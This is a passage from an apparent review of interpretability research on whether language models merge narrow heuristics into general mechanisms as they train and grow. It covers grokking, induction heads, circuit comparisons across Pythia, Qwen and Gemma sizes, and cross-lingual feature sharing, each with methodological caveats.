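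Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, found that heads attending to the previous token, the first half of the induction mechanism, appear after about 2 billion tokens in small Pythia models, with very similar timing across nine random starting points. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, showed that in a simplified transformer, three directions of change in the weights account for the induction head's appearance, and that the time it takes to appear grows with the square of the text's length. Trott notes that researchers still dispute how much of a large model's ability to learn from its prompt comes from induction heads.

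*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) comes closest to showing a general mechanism replacing a heuristic. Early in training, first-layer heads in its small two-layer model helped directly with the task, perhaps through fixed associations between tokens. By the end, cutting their direct route to the output lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, to 99.98 per cent, because second-layer induction heads had taken over. However, this model had only one task, like the modular-addition network.

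### When more training makes a network less general

More training does not always favour the general method. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Raventós, Paul and colleagues gave transformers prompts containing up to 16 examples. Each example paired eight numbers with a value y, which was their weighted sum plus noise. The weights stayed the same throughout a prompt, and the network had to predict each y from the examples before it. Each set of weights was one task.

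Training used a fixed collection of M tasks, which left the network two good methods. It could memorise the collection and estimate the weights as an average of the stored sets, counting those that fit the examples best most heavily:

w = Σ pᵢ wᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−(squared error of task i on the examples) / 2σ²),

where σ² is the amount of noise. Or it could use ridge regression, a general formula that needs no stored tasks:

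w = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy,

where X and y now hold all the examples so far and I is the identity matrix. Memorising gives the lowest possible loss on the training tasks, while ridge regression is best for new ones.

The predictions of transformers trained on few tasks matched memorisation, and those of transformers trained on many tasks matched ridge regression. For the main model, the change came between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below that range, training on more examples of each task moved the predictions towards memorisation. Above it, the same extra training moved them towards ridge regression, even though memorising would have given a lower training loss.

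In a smaller network trained on too few tasks, predictions first approached those of ridge regression and then moved away from them as training continued. The network became fairly general and then specialised, which is the reverse of the order in grokking.

Increasing model size did not help either. Making the small network deeper or wider raised the number of tasks it needed, presumably because a bigger network can memorise more. Widening the main model had no effect. Stronger weight decay lowered that number but made the predictions worse. These results suggest that, at least in such small networks, variety in the data matters more to generality than model size or length of training. However, the evidence comes from comparing predictions, and Raventós and colleagues did not trace the circuits that produce those predictions. They also point out that nobody knows how to count the tasks in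 ordinary text.

### Three heuristics and 98 per cent of the variance

Ordinary text offers plenty of simple patterns to learn before anything more general. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, tested how well such patterns account for the probabilities that models give to words. They studied more than 1,400 checkpoints, including Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and some models that are not transformers. Their three predictors were

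- how common the word is,
- how often it follows the four words before it (its 5-gram probability), and
- how close its meaning is to that of the preceding words.

At their best, these predictors explained between 86 and 98 per cent of the variance in a model's word probabilities, depending on the model. This peak came early in training, when the models mostly reproduced how common each word is. Later, longer word sequences mattered more and raw frequency mattered less. The variance explained then fell, most in the largest models, although after the earliest steps it never dropped below 50 per cent.

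The 98 per cent figure is a correlation from an early stage of training, so it does not measure how much of a trained language model's behaviour is heuristic. The largest models begin to outperform smaller ones on standard benchmarks only after the fit has started to fall. Even a model that understood a sentence perfectly would give high probabilities to common words and familiar phrases, because those words usually come next.

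The test could also miss reasoning altogether. It used words from natural sentences, and few of those words require reasoning to predict. If one word in a thousand is the answer to a calculation, a model that gets all of those words wrong could have almost the same overall fit as one that gets them all right. To learn about reasoning, researchers would need sentences where the familiar continuation is wrong.

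There is better evidence that the simple patterns never disappear. Michaelov and colleagues found that models keep giving common words more probability than 5-gram statistics warrant. They also cite research that found circuits for predicting a word from the previous one throughout training, though these circuits became less effective and less distinct. Other research they cite found that larger models have more neurons dedicated to particular word sequences. General mechanisms seem to form alongside these simple patterns without fully absorbing them.

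### Tracking features across checkpoints

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, studied the internal features of models during pretraining. They used a crosscoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary of features for several checkpoints. Separate autoencoders would give each checkpoint its own dictionary, with no reliable way to match features between them.

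They then estimated how much each feature helps a model choose the right verb form after a singular or plural subject. If E₁, E₂ and E₃ are the sizes of a feature's effect at three checkpoints, its share at the first is E₁ / (E₁ + E₂ + E₃). In a Pythia model with a billion parameters, the shares included these:

| What the feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
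| The word piece "ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The word "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The model's accuracy on the grammar test rose from about 50 per cent to more than 90 per cent between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, then stayed roughly level. Its features kept changing long after accuracy levelled off. In general, detectors for particular words and word pieces lost influence, while features for grammatical categories gained it. In BLOOM, a multilingual model, some features specific to one language were also replaced by features shared by several.

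Of the pretraining studies discussed here, this one comes closest to showing consolidation on ordinary text. Broad features gain influence as narrow ones lose it, in the same model and on the same task. But the change is incomplete, since the table shows that the detector for "woman" is still useful at the end. The crosscoder covered only the middle layer, so narrow detectors might still be in use in other layers. Bayazit and colleagues also estimated the effects from gradients and judged what features meant by reading the texts that activated them most, and both methods can introduce errors. Finally, a feature for plural nouns is a category that a procedure can use, not a procedure itself, and Tigges and colleagues found that the procedures for simple tasks in Pythia mostly keep the same steps after they form.

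### From small tables to large models

Some writers apply grokking to large language models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to suggest that training a model for much longer on the same data could take it from memorisation to understanding. If so, developers who are running out of high-quality text could train for longer on the text they already have.

The small experiments give weak grounds for expecting this. A table of 12,769 sums follows one short rule, and every missing entry can be worked out from the others. Ordinary text mixes many rules with facts that follow from none, such as the name of a country's capital, which a model has to memorise. Nanda and colleagues' network had also seen each training sum 14,000 times by the end of the cleanup phase, under strong weight decay. A language model usually sees most of its training text about once, so it has little opportunity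 to memorise everything first and generalise later. When Nanda and colleagues gave their networks enough data, the gap between training and test performance disappeared, although both still improved sharply.

Extra passes could even do harm, since Raventós and colleagues found that below a threshold of task diversity, more training on the same tasks made the network worse at new ones. Whether a language model with a limited supply of text would grok or specialise may depend on how varied that text is.

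In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for grokking in the pretraining of OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They compared ten checkpoints on mathematics, code, common-sense questions and chemistry. They counted a training text as memorised once the model's loss on it was low and stable. The model seemed to memorise different groups of texts at different times, and its performance on related test questions improved some time later. The delay was longer for harder material. The model's abilities did not all jump together.

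This may not be grokking in the original sense, for two reasons. First, in a single pass, the loss on a text can become low before the model has trained on that text. Li and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies might have called this generalisation. Second, they grouped the test questions by the checkpoint from which the model consistently answered them correctly. Any group chosen this way will show a jump at about that checkpoint, however gradually the model's overall ability improves.

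Their analysis of the model's internals is more informative. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many alternative blocks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. The researchers listed the experts that mattered most for each text, layer by layer, and measured the distance between two texts as the number of changes needed to turn one list into the other. If two texts used experts 3, 7, 2 and 3, 5, 2, the distance would be 1.

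Early in training, nearly all texts took the same route. The routes then diverged, but once the loss on a group of texts had settled, that group's routes became more alike again. The early uniformity resembles what Li and Subramani saw at the start of OLMo-2-1B's training. The later convergence is new, and would be expected if the model were developing shared ways to process related texts. This convergence was strongest in the early layers, but in the final layer the routes diverged further.

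Test scores rose as routes became more similar, and the correlations between route distance and score were between −0.93 and −0.98. But these come from ten checkpoints at most, and any two quantities that change steadily during training will correlate strongly. Two texts can also pass through the same expert and use different neurons inside it, just as different tasks can share an MLP block. The routes are therefore evidence that texts share more parts of the network late in pretraining, but not that one procedure has replaced many. Nikankin and colleagues did follow individual rules across checkpoints, in Pythia's arithmetic, and found that the heuristics accumulated gradually and nothing replaced them.

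## Comparing circuits in small and large models

Researchers look for the same circuit in models of several sizes because following one network through training cannot show what a larger network would have learned from the same text.

### What has to stay the same

Ideally, the models would differ only in size. They would have the same architecture, train on the same text in the same order and do the same task equally well. Researchers would search all of them for circuits with the same tool at the same setting.

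The Pythia models meet the condition about text. Their architecture is less uniform, because a model can gain parameters through more layers, more heads or longer vectors. Pythia-410M has 24 layers of 16 heads, while the larger Pythia-1B has 16 layers of 8. Bayat Makou and colleagues, who looked for the copying circuit in five sizes, removed connections between components one at a time and kept those whose removal changed the output by more than a set threshold:

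| Model | Connections in the model | Share kept | Number kept (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 1,324 | 30.9% | 410 |
| Pythia-160M | 11,467 | 12.3% | 1,410 |
| Pythia-410M | 80,581 | 4.4% | 3,550 |
| Pythia-1B | 10,009 | 9.1% | 910 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 80,581 | 2.8% | 2,260 |

Circuits mostly take up a smaller share of the model as models grow, but their absolute size shows no trend. The closest comparison is between the 410M and 1.4B models, which have the same number of layers and heads, and the larger model has the smaller circuit. However, the 1.4B model's threshold was one step looser. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that one step changes a circuit's size by a factor of two or three, which is more than enough to explain the difference.

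Keeping the task the same is also hard. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares 32 variants of four standard tasks, including the one with John and Mary. For some pairs of variants, the circuit found for each variant doesn't explain the model's behaviour on the other. If researchers reword the prompts to suit a different model, they may mistake the effect of the wording for an effect of size.

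### One method from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters

Tigges and colleagues gave the Pythia models four tasks:

- in the sentence about John and Mary, name the person who receives the drink
- after "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't", prefer "he" to "she"
- after "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", give two digits above 32
- after "The keys on the cabinet", prefer "are" to "is".

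They tested behaviour in models of up to 12 billion parameters and looked for circuits in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at checkpoints spread over 300 billion tokens of training. At each checkpoint they scored every connection with EAP-IG, then searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80 per cent of the full model's performance.

All the models except the smallest ended up about equally good at the tasks and learned each one after a similar number of tokens. Extra size sped up learning only to a point. On the names task, models from 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, and the two largest were about as slow as Pythia-160M.

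The attention heads behind these abilities also appeared at similar points in training across models. Induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens in most models, as did successor heads, which promote the next item in a series. The heads that copy the right name appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the rise in performance. Tigges and colleagues suggest that models first learn what their training data most often require. If so, models trained on the same text would learn the same things at about the same time.

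Individual attention heads changed roles during training while performance stayed level. In Pythia-160M, one head began copying names at 4 billion tokens and stopped at 30 billion. Near the end of training, the main successor head lost its role to a head in the last layer.

To check whether the method had changed too, Tigges and colleagues split the names task into its three steps: detecting the repeated name, steering attention away from it and writing the answer. For each step they computed

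share explained = (effect of ablating heads of the known type) / (effect of ablating all heads that could influence that step).

If removing the inhibition heads' influence on the copying heads lowers the score by 6 units, and removing every earlier head's influence on them lowers it by 10, the inhibition heads' share is 60 per cent. The shares were generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the last step. They stayed steady from the time the circuit formed until the end of training in every model from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The one clear difference between the models was that Pythia-160M had no heads that simply detect duplicates and relied on induction heads instead.

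Larger models tended to have larger circuits. The correlation between model size and the number of components in the circuit was 0.9 for the task with years, 0.72 for names and for verbs, and 0.6 for pronouns. With at most six model sizes, a correlation of 0.6 could easily be chance. Tigges and colleagues found that larger models had more heads doing the same job, rather than more specialised heads.

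This is good evidence that an algorithm can stay the same as models grow. It is much weaker evidence about merging, because the comparison follows each task's circuit separately. If circuits merged with scale, those for different tasks, such as names and years, would have more in common at 2.8 billion parameters than at 160 million. The two tasks do share induction heads, but small models already have those. Extra heads with the same role are redundant, which is hard to interpret as many rules merging into one.

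All four tasks are easy, and Tigges and colleagues checked the algorithm only for the one about names, which further limits the result. With a share of 50 per cent, half the effect at that step could also come from heads of no known type, and those could differ between model sizes. So the study rules out only the possibility that models above 160 million parameters switch to a new main method for one easy task.

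### Grammar that is already shared at one billion parameters

*Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (Kumon and Yanaka, 2026) compared several constructions at each size in a set of larger models. In "The man knows who the teacher liked", "who" is the object of "liked", which leaves a gap after the verb where "her" cannot go. Relative clauses and several other constructions have the same kind of gap. In Pythia-1B, patching pointed to the same few attention heads for all seven constructions tested. Amplifying three of those heads improved performance on most of the related sentence types in a separate grammar test, except where the model was already near the maximum.

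The sharing also held in Pythia-2.8B and 6.9B and in Google's Gemma 3 models with 1 and 12 billion parameters. Models with more layers performed the computation earlier in the network. Pythia-2.8B and 6.9B have the same number of layers and heads, and their results were similar, so greater width alone made little difference.

Words like "any" gave a different result. They need a suitable context, such as a negation, a question or an "if", and the components that mattered in Pythia-1B varied from one context to another. So Pythia-1B has a shared mechanism for one part of grammar but not for another. Following "any" through larger models would test whether mechanisms merge better than following the names task would, because the mechanisms for "any" are still separate in Pythia-1B.

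### Attention design and the single bottleneck

Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, argues that the design of a model's attention matters more than its parameter count. An attention head's queries and keys determine which tokens it reads, and its values determine what it copies from them. Each head in Pythia has its own queries, keys and values, whereas heads in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models have their own queries but share keys and values in groups of six or seven.

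Venkatesh removed heads one by one, most important first, and counted how many removals it took to do 80 per cent damage to a task:

| Model | Names | Repeated random sequences | Facts that all sizes in the family know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | cannot do the task | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
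| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The gap between the Pythia and Qwen families is large, but a single removal can disable more heads in Qwen. Removing shared keys and values disables six or seven Qwen heads at once, which is half the heads in a layer of the 1.5-billion-parameter model. That model's five top-scoring heads for the names task all belong to one such group, as we would expect if removing any member disabled the whole group. Removing Pythia's heads in groups of six or seven would make the comparison fairer.

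The families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe, as Venkatesh acknowledges, so the study can't isolate the effect of attention design. But other evidence suggests that size is far from the only factor that shapes circuits. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports that circuits for tasks that combine simpler skills differ between architectures even when all the models have about one billion parameters.

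Within Pythia, three reasonable ways of counting head removals give different trends with model size. When Venkatesh tested each model on all the facts it knew, the number of removals fell from 135 to 36 to 4 as size increased, which could suggest that knowledge became concentrated in a few heads. But the largest model knew 357 facts and the smallest only 91. On the 84 facts that all three models knew, the numbers showed no steady trend, at 135, 50 and 93. As a share of each model's heads, however, they fall from 94 to 13 to 9 per cent.

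The claim most relevant to consolidation is that factual recall in Qwen2.5 undergoes a "phase transition" between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Ablating first-layer attention reduces accuracy by 36 per cent in the smallest model, 97 per cent in the middle one and 93 per cent in the largest. In the smallest model, the most important attention head is a few layers after the first.

Three model sizes, only one of them below the supposed threshold, are too few to distinguish a sudden change from a steep but gradual one. The paper is also inconsistent about the smallest model, which needs eight removals according to the text but one according to the results table. If the table is right, recall has a single bottleneck at every size, and only its location changes.

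Two tasks can depend on the same bottleneck without sharing a general mechanism. Cutting the optic nerves stops a person from both reading and recognising faces, but that does not show that the two skills work in the same way. The bottleneck here is in the first attention layer, and all later layers depend on its output. Going by the head numbers, the names task in the two larger Qwen models depends on the same shared keys and values as the facts do. Like the components that Li and Subramani found in every task's circuit, these keys and values could be general machinery or basic processing that any text needs. Venkatesh's control ablations were in other layers, so they do not distinguish between these possibilities.

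A compact circuit can still implement a heuristic rather than a general mechanism. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) found a circuit with only four connections that determines whether a model closes a Python list with one bracket or two. The circuit averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text, so the signal weakens as the list gets longer, and the model eventually closes a nested list incorrectly.

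### Cases where size does change the mechanism

If a prompt gives ten pairs of words and their opposites, many models will supply the opposite of an eleventh word. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, asked which heads make this possible in 12 models from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, with function-vector heads, whose output represents the task. When researchers average that output over many prompts for one task and insert it into a prompt with scrambled examples, it helps the model do the task.

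Some heads do both jobs to some degree, so Yin and Steinhardt removed each kind while sparing the strongest heads of the other. In the smallest model, removing either kind did about equal harm. In models above one billion parameters, removing induction heads did about as little harm as removing random heads, but removing function-vector heads did a lot of harm. So the main mechanism changes with model size here, unlike in the names task.

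The function-vector mechanism is also more general in one respect. Yin and Steinhardt identified the function-vector heads on 26 tasks and measured the damage from ablating them on 19 others, so the same heads serve tasks that weren't used to find them. Some of these heads are induction heads early in training and become function-vector heads later, and the researchers saw no head change in the other direction. This looks more like consolidation than anything in the names task.

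However, although removing the heads does more harm in larger models, their function-vector scores show no clear trend with size. The comparison also does not control for how well each model performs the tasks, and a small model that performs badly has less accuracy to lose. Finally, the heads transmit a different vector for each task, so later layers could still apply separate rules to each one.

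Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, offer an explanation of scale that involves no merging. In their simplified model, the value of learning a feature is

utility = (how often its task occurs) × (how much the feature matters to that task),

and a network with room for N features ends up with the N most useful. Suppose task A makes up 95 per cent of the data and task B 5 per cent, and each task's successive features matter 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and 1/25 as much as its first. A's features then have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.06 and 0.04, and B's first has 0.05. A network with room for four features spends them all on A. Only with a fifth does it start to learn B.

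They tested the idea on OLMo models from 4 million to 4 billion parameters, trained on the same text with two artificial tasks mixed in at controlled rates. One task was to compare tokens according to a hidden order, and the other was modular addition. Larger models learned the tasks even when examples were rarer, and they got unseen cases right. In a 20-million-parameter model, updates from ordinary text often disturbed the neurons used for the comparison task, so the model lost much of what it had learned before it saw the next examples. A one-billion-parameter model had almost no such interference.

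In this experiment, larger models have room for more mechanisms. Some of these are general within their own task. For example, the larger models represent modular addition with waves, much as the small grokking networks do. But the experiment isn't evidence against mechanisms merging across tasks, because the simplified model assumes that tasks share no features, and Huang and colleagues did not examine whether the larger OLMo models reused their ordinary arithmetic for the artificial addition.

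Gao and colleagues found that circuits can even shrink as models grow. They trained a model on Python code with most of its weights forced to zero, so that each neuron had few connections. When they made the model larger but kept the number of nonzero weights fixed, it predicted code better, and the circuits for 20 simple tasks got smaller at the same level of error. Tasks may share neurons when a network has too few and use separate ones when it has more. If so, some of the overlap in a small model would come from a shortage of neurons, and less overlap in a larger one would not mean that it had lost a general mechanism. But these models were small and artificially constrained, and ordinary ones may behave differently.

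### Why larger models look more fragmented

The same tool can also make a larger model appear to have more separate rules. Bayat Makou and colleagues searched for the copying circuit using words from four frequency bands, plus a mixture. In Pythia-70M, 65.5 per cent of all the connections they found appeared in all five conditions, compared with only 15.4 per cent in Pythia-1.4B. Taken at face value, this would mean that the larger model has developed separate machinery for rare and common words.

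But in the smallest model, connections found for only one band improved copying in the other conditions 81 per cent as much as in their own, and in the largest model 97 per cent as much. The largest model has more interchangeable routes for the same computation, and the tool keeps a somewhat arbitrary selection of them.

Comparing features may present the same problem if researchers give the larger model a larger autoencoder dictionary, because a larger dictionary tends to produce more narrow features regardless of the model's size. Using one dictionary for both models avoids this. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) did so in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* by learning a linear map between the activations of a small model and a larger one from the same family. Many features transfer through this map, which suggests that the two models organise much of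 their information similarly.

A dictionary carried over from the small model, though, can describe only directions that the translation reaches, so it misses whatever is new in the large model. The loss figures suggest that the large model does contain something new. GPT-2 Small has a loss of 3.07 and GPT-2 Medium 2.77. When Chen and colleagues fed translated activations from the middle of the small model into the later layers of the larger one, the loss was 3.08. The larger model's later layers could use the small model's information but could not make up for what the small model's earlier layers had left out.

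### Tasks with nothing left to learn

On the copying task, every Pythia model above 70 million parameters gets at least 92.9 per cent of the answers right. When a small model's procedure already works this well, a larger model is almost certain to use the same circuit. Harder tasks leave more room for the circuit to change with scale, but the small model fails at them and so has no working circuit to compare.

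To get around this, researchers can compare a small model at the end of training with a larger one at an earlier checkpoint, when both have the same accuracy on a hard task, and then track the larger model as it becomes more accurate. They can also start from a task that only the larger model can do and look for the mechanisms it uses. Suppose a small model can add but can't work out what time a train arrives, and a larger one can do both. If the larger model's arrival times depend on its addition circuit, and an intermediate sum taken from one task works in the other, then the new ability uses a mechanism that the tasks share. If the model still gets arrival times right when researchers disable that circuit, it has probably learned a separate set of rules.

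## Checking whether larger models share more across languages

When two tasks use the same parts of a model, it is often unclear whether they share a procedure or just have similar prompts. Translation helps separate these possibilities. Asking for the opposite of "small" in English and in Chinese poses the same question with no words in common, so parts of a model that respond to both are unlikely to be responding to the wording.

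Languages also offer a simple case where consolidation could occur. A model could learn the opposite of "small" separately in every language it knows, or learn it once and translate the result. If larger models duplicate less of this learning, scale is merging some procedures. But merging copies of one procedure is presumably easier than merging procedures for different tasks, so this result would only partly support consolidation.

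### The opposite of "small" in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues used the same method as for 36 + 59 to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers this question in English, French and Chinese. Each prompt ended with an opening quotation mark, so the next word had to be the answer.

The three circuits look very similar. Features for smallness combine with features for "antonym" to activate features for "large". Most of these features are language-independent, meaning they are active for the same concept in any language. Other features represent which language the text is in, based partly on the style of the quotation mark. Later layers use both kinds of information to produce "big", "grand" or "大".

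To test this account, the researchers changed the operation, the concept and the language one at a time. They first changed the operation by suppressing the antonym features and activating synonym features from an English prompt, both at the last token in the middle layers. The model then gave a synonym of "small" in each prompt's language. Next, they changed the concept by inserting features for heat, taken from an English prompt about "hot", at the word "small", "petit" or "小". The model then gave the opposite of "hot", again in the prompt's language. Finally, they replaced the language-tracking features in the first few layers, and the model gave the same answer in a different language.

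The operation swap is the most informative about consolidation because it tests whether the operations themselves are shared, which the swaps of France for China left open. An operation taken from English also works in French and Chinese, as it would if the model had one procedure with separate settings for operation, concept and language.

The evidence is still limited. The operation swap took effect only when the synonym features were about four times as strong as normal, although this threshold was similar in all three languages. The method also treats attention as fixed, but the antonym features seem to work by changing what attention heads attend to, so the method shows the step from "small" to "large" least clearly. The circuits also aren't identical across the languages. Of the 27 features in the language-independent groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were among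 the most influential on all three.

### More than twice the overlap

To see whether such sharing is common, Lindsey and colleagues had Claude translate paragraphs on many topics into French and Chinese. For each layer and pair of languages, they computed the Jaccard index of the features active in the two versions. As a baseline, they measured the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages, since some features are active on almost any text.

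Feature overlap between languages was highest in the middle layers, while features in the first and last layers were highly language-specific. Overlap was also higher in Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between Chinese and the two languages with Latin letters. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, reports that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Haiku as in the smaller model.

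Two models are too few to establish a trend, and these two probably differ in more than size. Lindsey and colleagues identify the second only as "the smaller model" in their discussion of languages. It may be the 18-layer model that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used to develop the method in *Circuit Tracing*. If so, its largest feature dictionary had 10 million entries, compared with 30 million for Haiku. A larger dictionary could lower the overlap by splitting a shared feature into one for each language, or raise it by including rare concepts that several languages share.

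The smaller model may also have seen less Chinese, and better training can increase sharing even when model size stays the same. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025) compares three generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, all with about 7 billion parameters. The ratio of neurons shared between languages to neurons exclusive to one language rose with each generation.

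The meaning of "more than twice" also depends on the baseline overlap between unrelated paragraphs, which Anthropic's summary does not mention. In an invented example, overlap between translations is 0.10 in the smaller model and 0.21 in the larger one, while the baseline is 0.05 in the smaller model and 0.16 in the larger one. The overlap between translations more than doubles, but it exceeds the baseline by 0.05 in both models.

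### Whether the shared space is English

Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku's shared features favour English. The features for "large" push more directly towards the English words "large" and "big" than towards their translations, which depend more on extra features for producing a word in a particular language. The researchers describe English as the model's default output.

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) had found a similar bias in Meta's Llama-2 models, whose training text was about 90 per cent English. They asked the models to translate words such as the French "fleur" into Chinese and read the layers with the logit lens. The first half of the layers showed no relevant word. Then "flower" appeared, and the Chinese word "花" replaced it only in the last few layers. This happened at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Wendler and colleagues doubt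 that the models literally translate into English first. They argue that the middle layers represent concepts that are largely separate from the words of any language but closer to English words than to others.

The bias seems to come from the training data. In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) found the reverse pattern in Baichuan-2, which was trained mainly on Chinese. Its middle layers were closer to Chinese words even when the input was English. BLOOM, which was trained on a more balanced mix, showed no clear bias toward any language. Yet in BLOOM too, the middle layers represented an English sentence and its Chinese translation more similarly than two unrelated sentences.

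Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, tested the role of English by training their own models on five languages, with English making up between 20 and 90 per cent of the text. They scored each feature by

H = −Σ p_l log p_l,

where p_l is the share of the feature's activity that falls in language l. After rescaling, a feature active in only one language scores 0, and one equally active in all five scores 1. In the 12-layer models, scores were highest in the middle layers for every mixture, and also in a model trained on no English at all. Translated text does not seem to be essential either. *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026) reports a partly shared space in a 1.4-billion-parameter model whose developers had added no translations to its training text.

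Harrasse and colleagues' 4-layer model had no such peak, which they take as a sign that sharing requires a minimum size. However, that model learned from simple stories and the 12-layer ones from web pages, so the training data could also explain the difference. The 12-layer models have only about 178 million parameters, so if larger models differ, it is probably in how much they share.

### One language, two alphabets and five model sizes

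The best open evidence on the amount of sharing comes from *One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026). Serbian speakers write in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, so a model can receive the same sentence as entirely different tokens. Karne compared which features were active in five Gemma 3 models for 30 sentences, their paraphrases and 30 unrelated sentences. Each dictionary had 65,536 features per layer, which avoids one possible problem with Anthropic's comparison.

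| Gemma 3 model | Same sentence, other alphabet | Paraphrase, same alphabet | Paraphrase, other alphabet | Unrelated sentence, other alphabet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270 million parameters | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| 1 billion | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| 4 billion | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| 12 billion | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| 27 billion | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.21 |

Larger models depend less on spelling than smaller ones. In the smallest model, changing the alphabet altered the features more than rewording the sentence did. At 1 billion parameters the two changes had about the same effect, and in larger models rewording had the greater effect.

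The excess over unrelated sentences grew from 0.08 to 0.44, but more than half of this growth came from a fall in the baseline, the overlap between unrelated sentences. Larger models are better at telling unrelated sentences apart, which isn't the same as sharing more. A paraphrase in the other alphabet is the closest of these comparisons to a translation, because both the words and the letters change. Its overlap hardly changed with model size, although its excess over the baseline rose from about 0.07 to 0.26. Karne suggests that larger models recognise the common meaning better but are also more sensitive to the choice of words.

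The study covers one language and looks only at the last token of each sentence, in three or four layers per model. The results show that larger models represent the two versions more similarly. Karne did not intervene on the features, so the results do not show that the models use the shared features in the same way.

### Features tied to a language or an alphabet

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, seem at first to have found the opposite. They selected neurons and features that respond mainly to one language, then used a program to rewrite text in Latin letters. For Hindi and other languages with their own scripts, the sets selected before and after rewriting usually overlapped by less than 0.3. The rewritten text did not activate the sets for English either. The separation persisted in models with 8 and 9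 billion parameters.

But Karne counted every active feature, whereas Verma and colleagues looked mainly at those already tied to particular languages. A model needs some language-specific features to write in the right alphabet, however many others it shares across languages. Machine-transliterated Hindi is also probably much rarer in training text than Serbian in either alphabet. When Verma and colleagues intervened on the models, the units that mattered most for generating text were those that stayed the same when the surface form changed.

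In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) found 540 language-specific features among about two million in Llama 3.2 1B. Under their strict definition, a feature had to be active on more than 10 per cent of tokens and in at least 98 per cent of the examples in its language, and less than half as often in any of the other 14 languages. A feature for one Turkish word would fail this test, so the small count does not mean that nearly all the other features are shared across languages.

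Most of the 540 features are in the middle to late layers, and activating them can change the language the model writes in. Features shared by at least nine languages are mostly in the early to middle layers. Lindsey and colleagues found roughly the same arrangement in Haiku, with shared processing followed by conversion into a particular language.

### When sharing develops in training

If separate copies merge during training, earlier checkpoints should still contain them. Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, looked for them in BLOOM-560M. For each of 200 concepts, such as "earthquake", they ranked the neurons in each language by how well their activity predicted whether a sentence contained the concept. Late in training, two languages shared on average about a sixth of their top 500 neurons for a concept (a Jaccard index of 0.09). This overlap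 was small but well above chance, and it was much lower early in training.

They also activated the neurons found with Spanish text and let the model write freely. Activating the earthquake neurons made the model write about earthquakes in Spanish at step 10,000, but in English at step 400,000. The neurons had apparently kept the concept and lost most of their connection to Spanish. This is close to what we would expect from consolidation, and Bayazit and colleagues found a similar shift in BLOOM using a crosscoder. However, the mechanism here is a representation of a concept, not a procedure that uses it.

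Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, found less sign of an early phase with separate copies. They studied 26 checkpoints of EuroLLM-1.7B, a model for European languages. In their example, the model has to translate the Estonian word for "skirt" into French. The researchers replace its activations with those for "mill", averaged over translations between other languages. If the model then writes "moulin", French for "mill", it can use a concept taken from other languages.

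Across the checkpoints, such patches usually worked about as well as, or better than, asking the model to translate the new word directly. Patches taken from English alone were only slightly better early in training when the answer was in English, and no better when it was in Russian or Chinese. Körner and colleagues conclude that separate concept spaces do not clearly precede the shared one.

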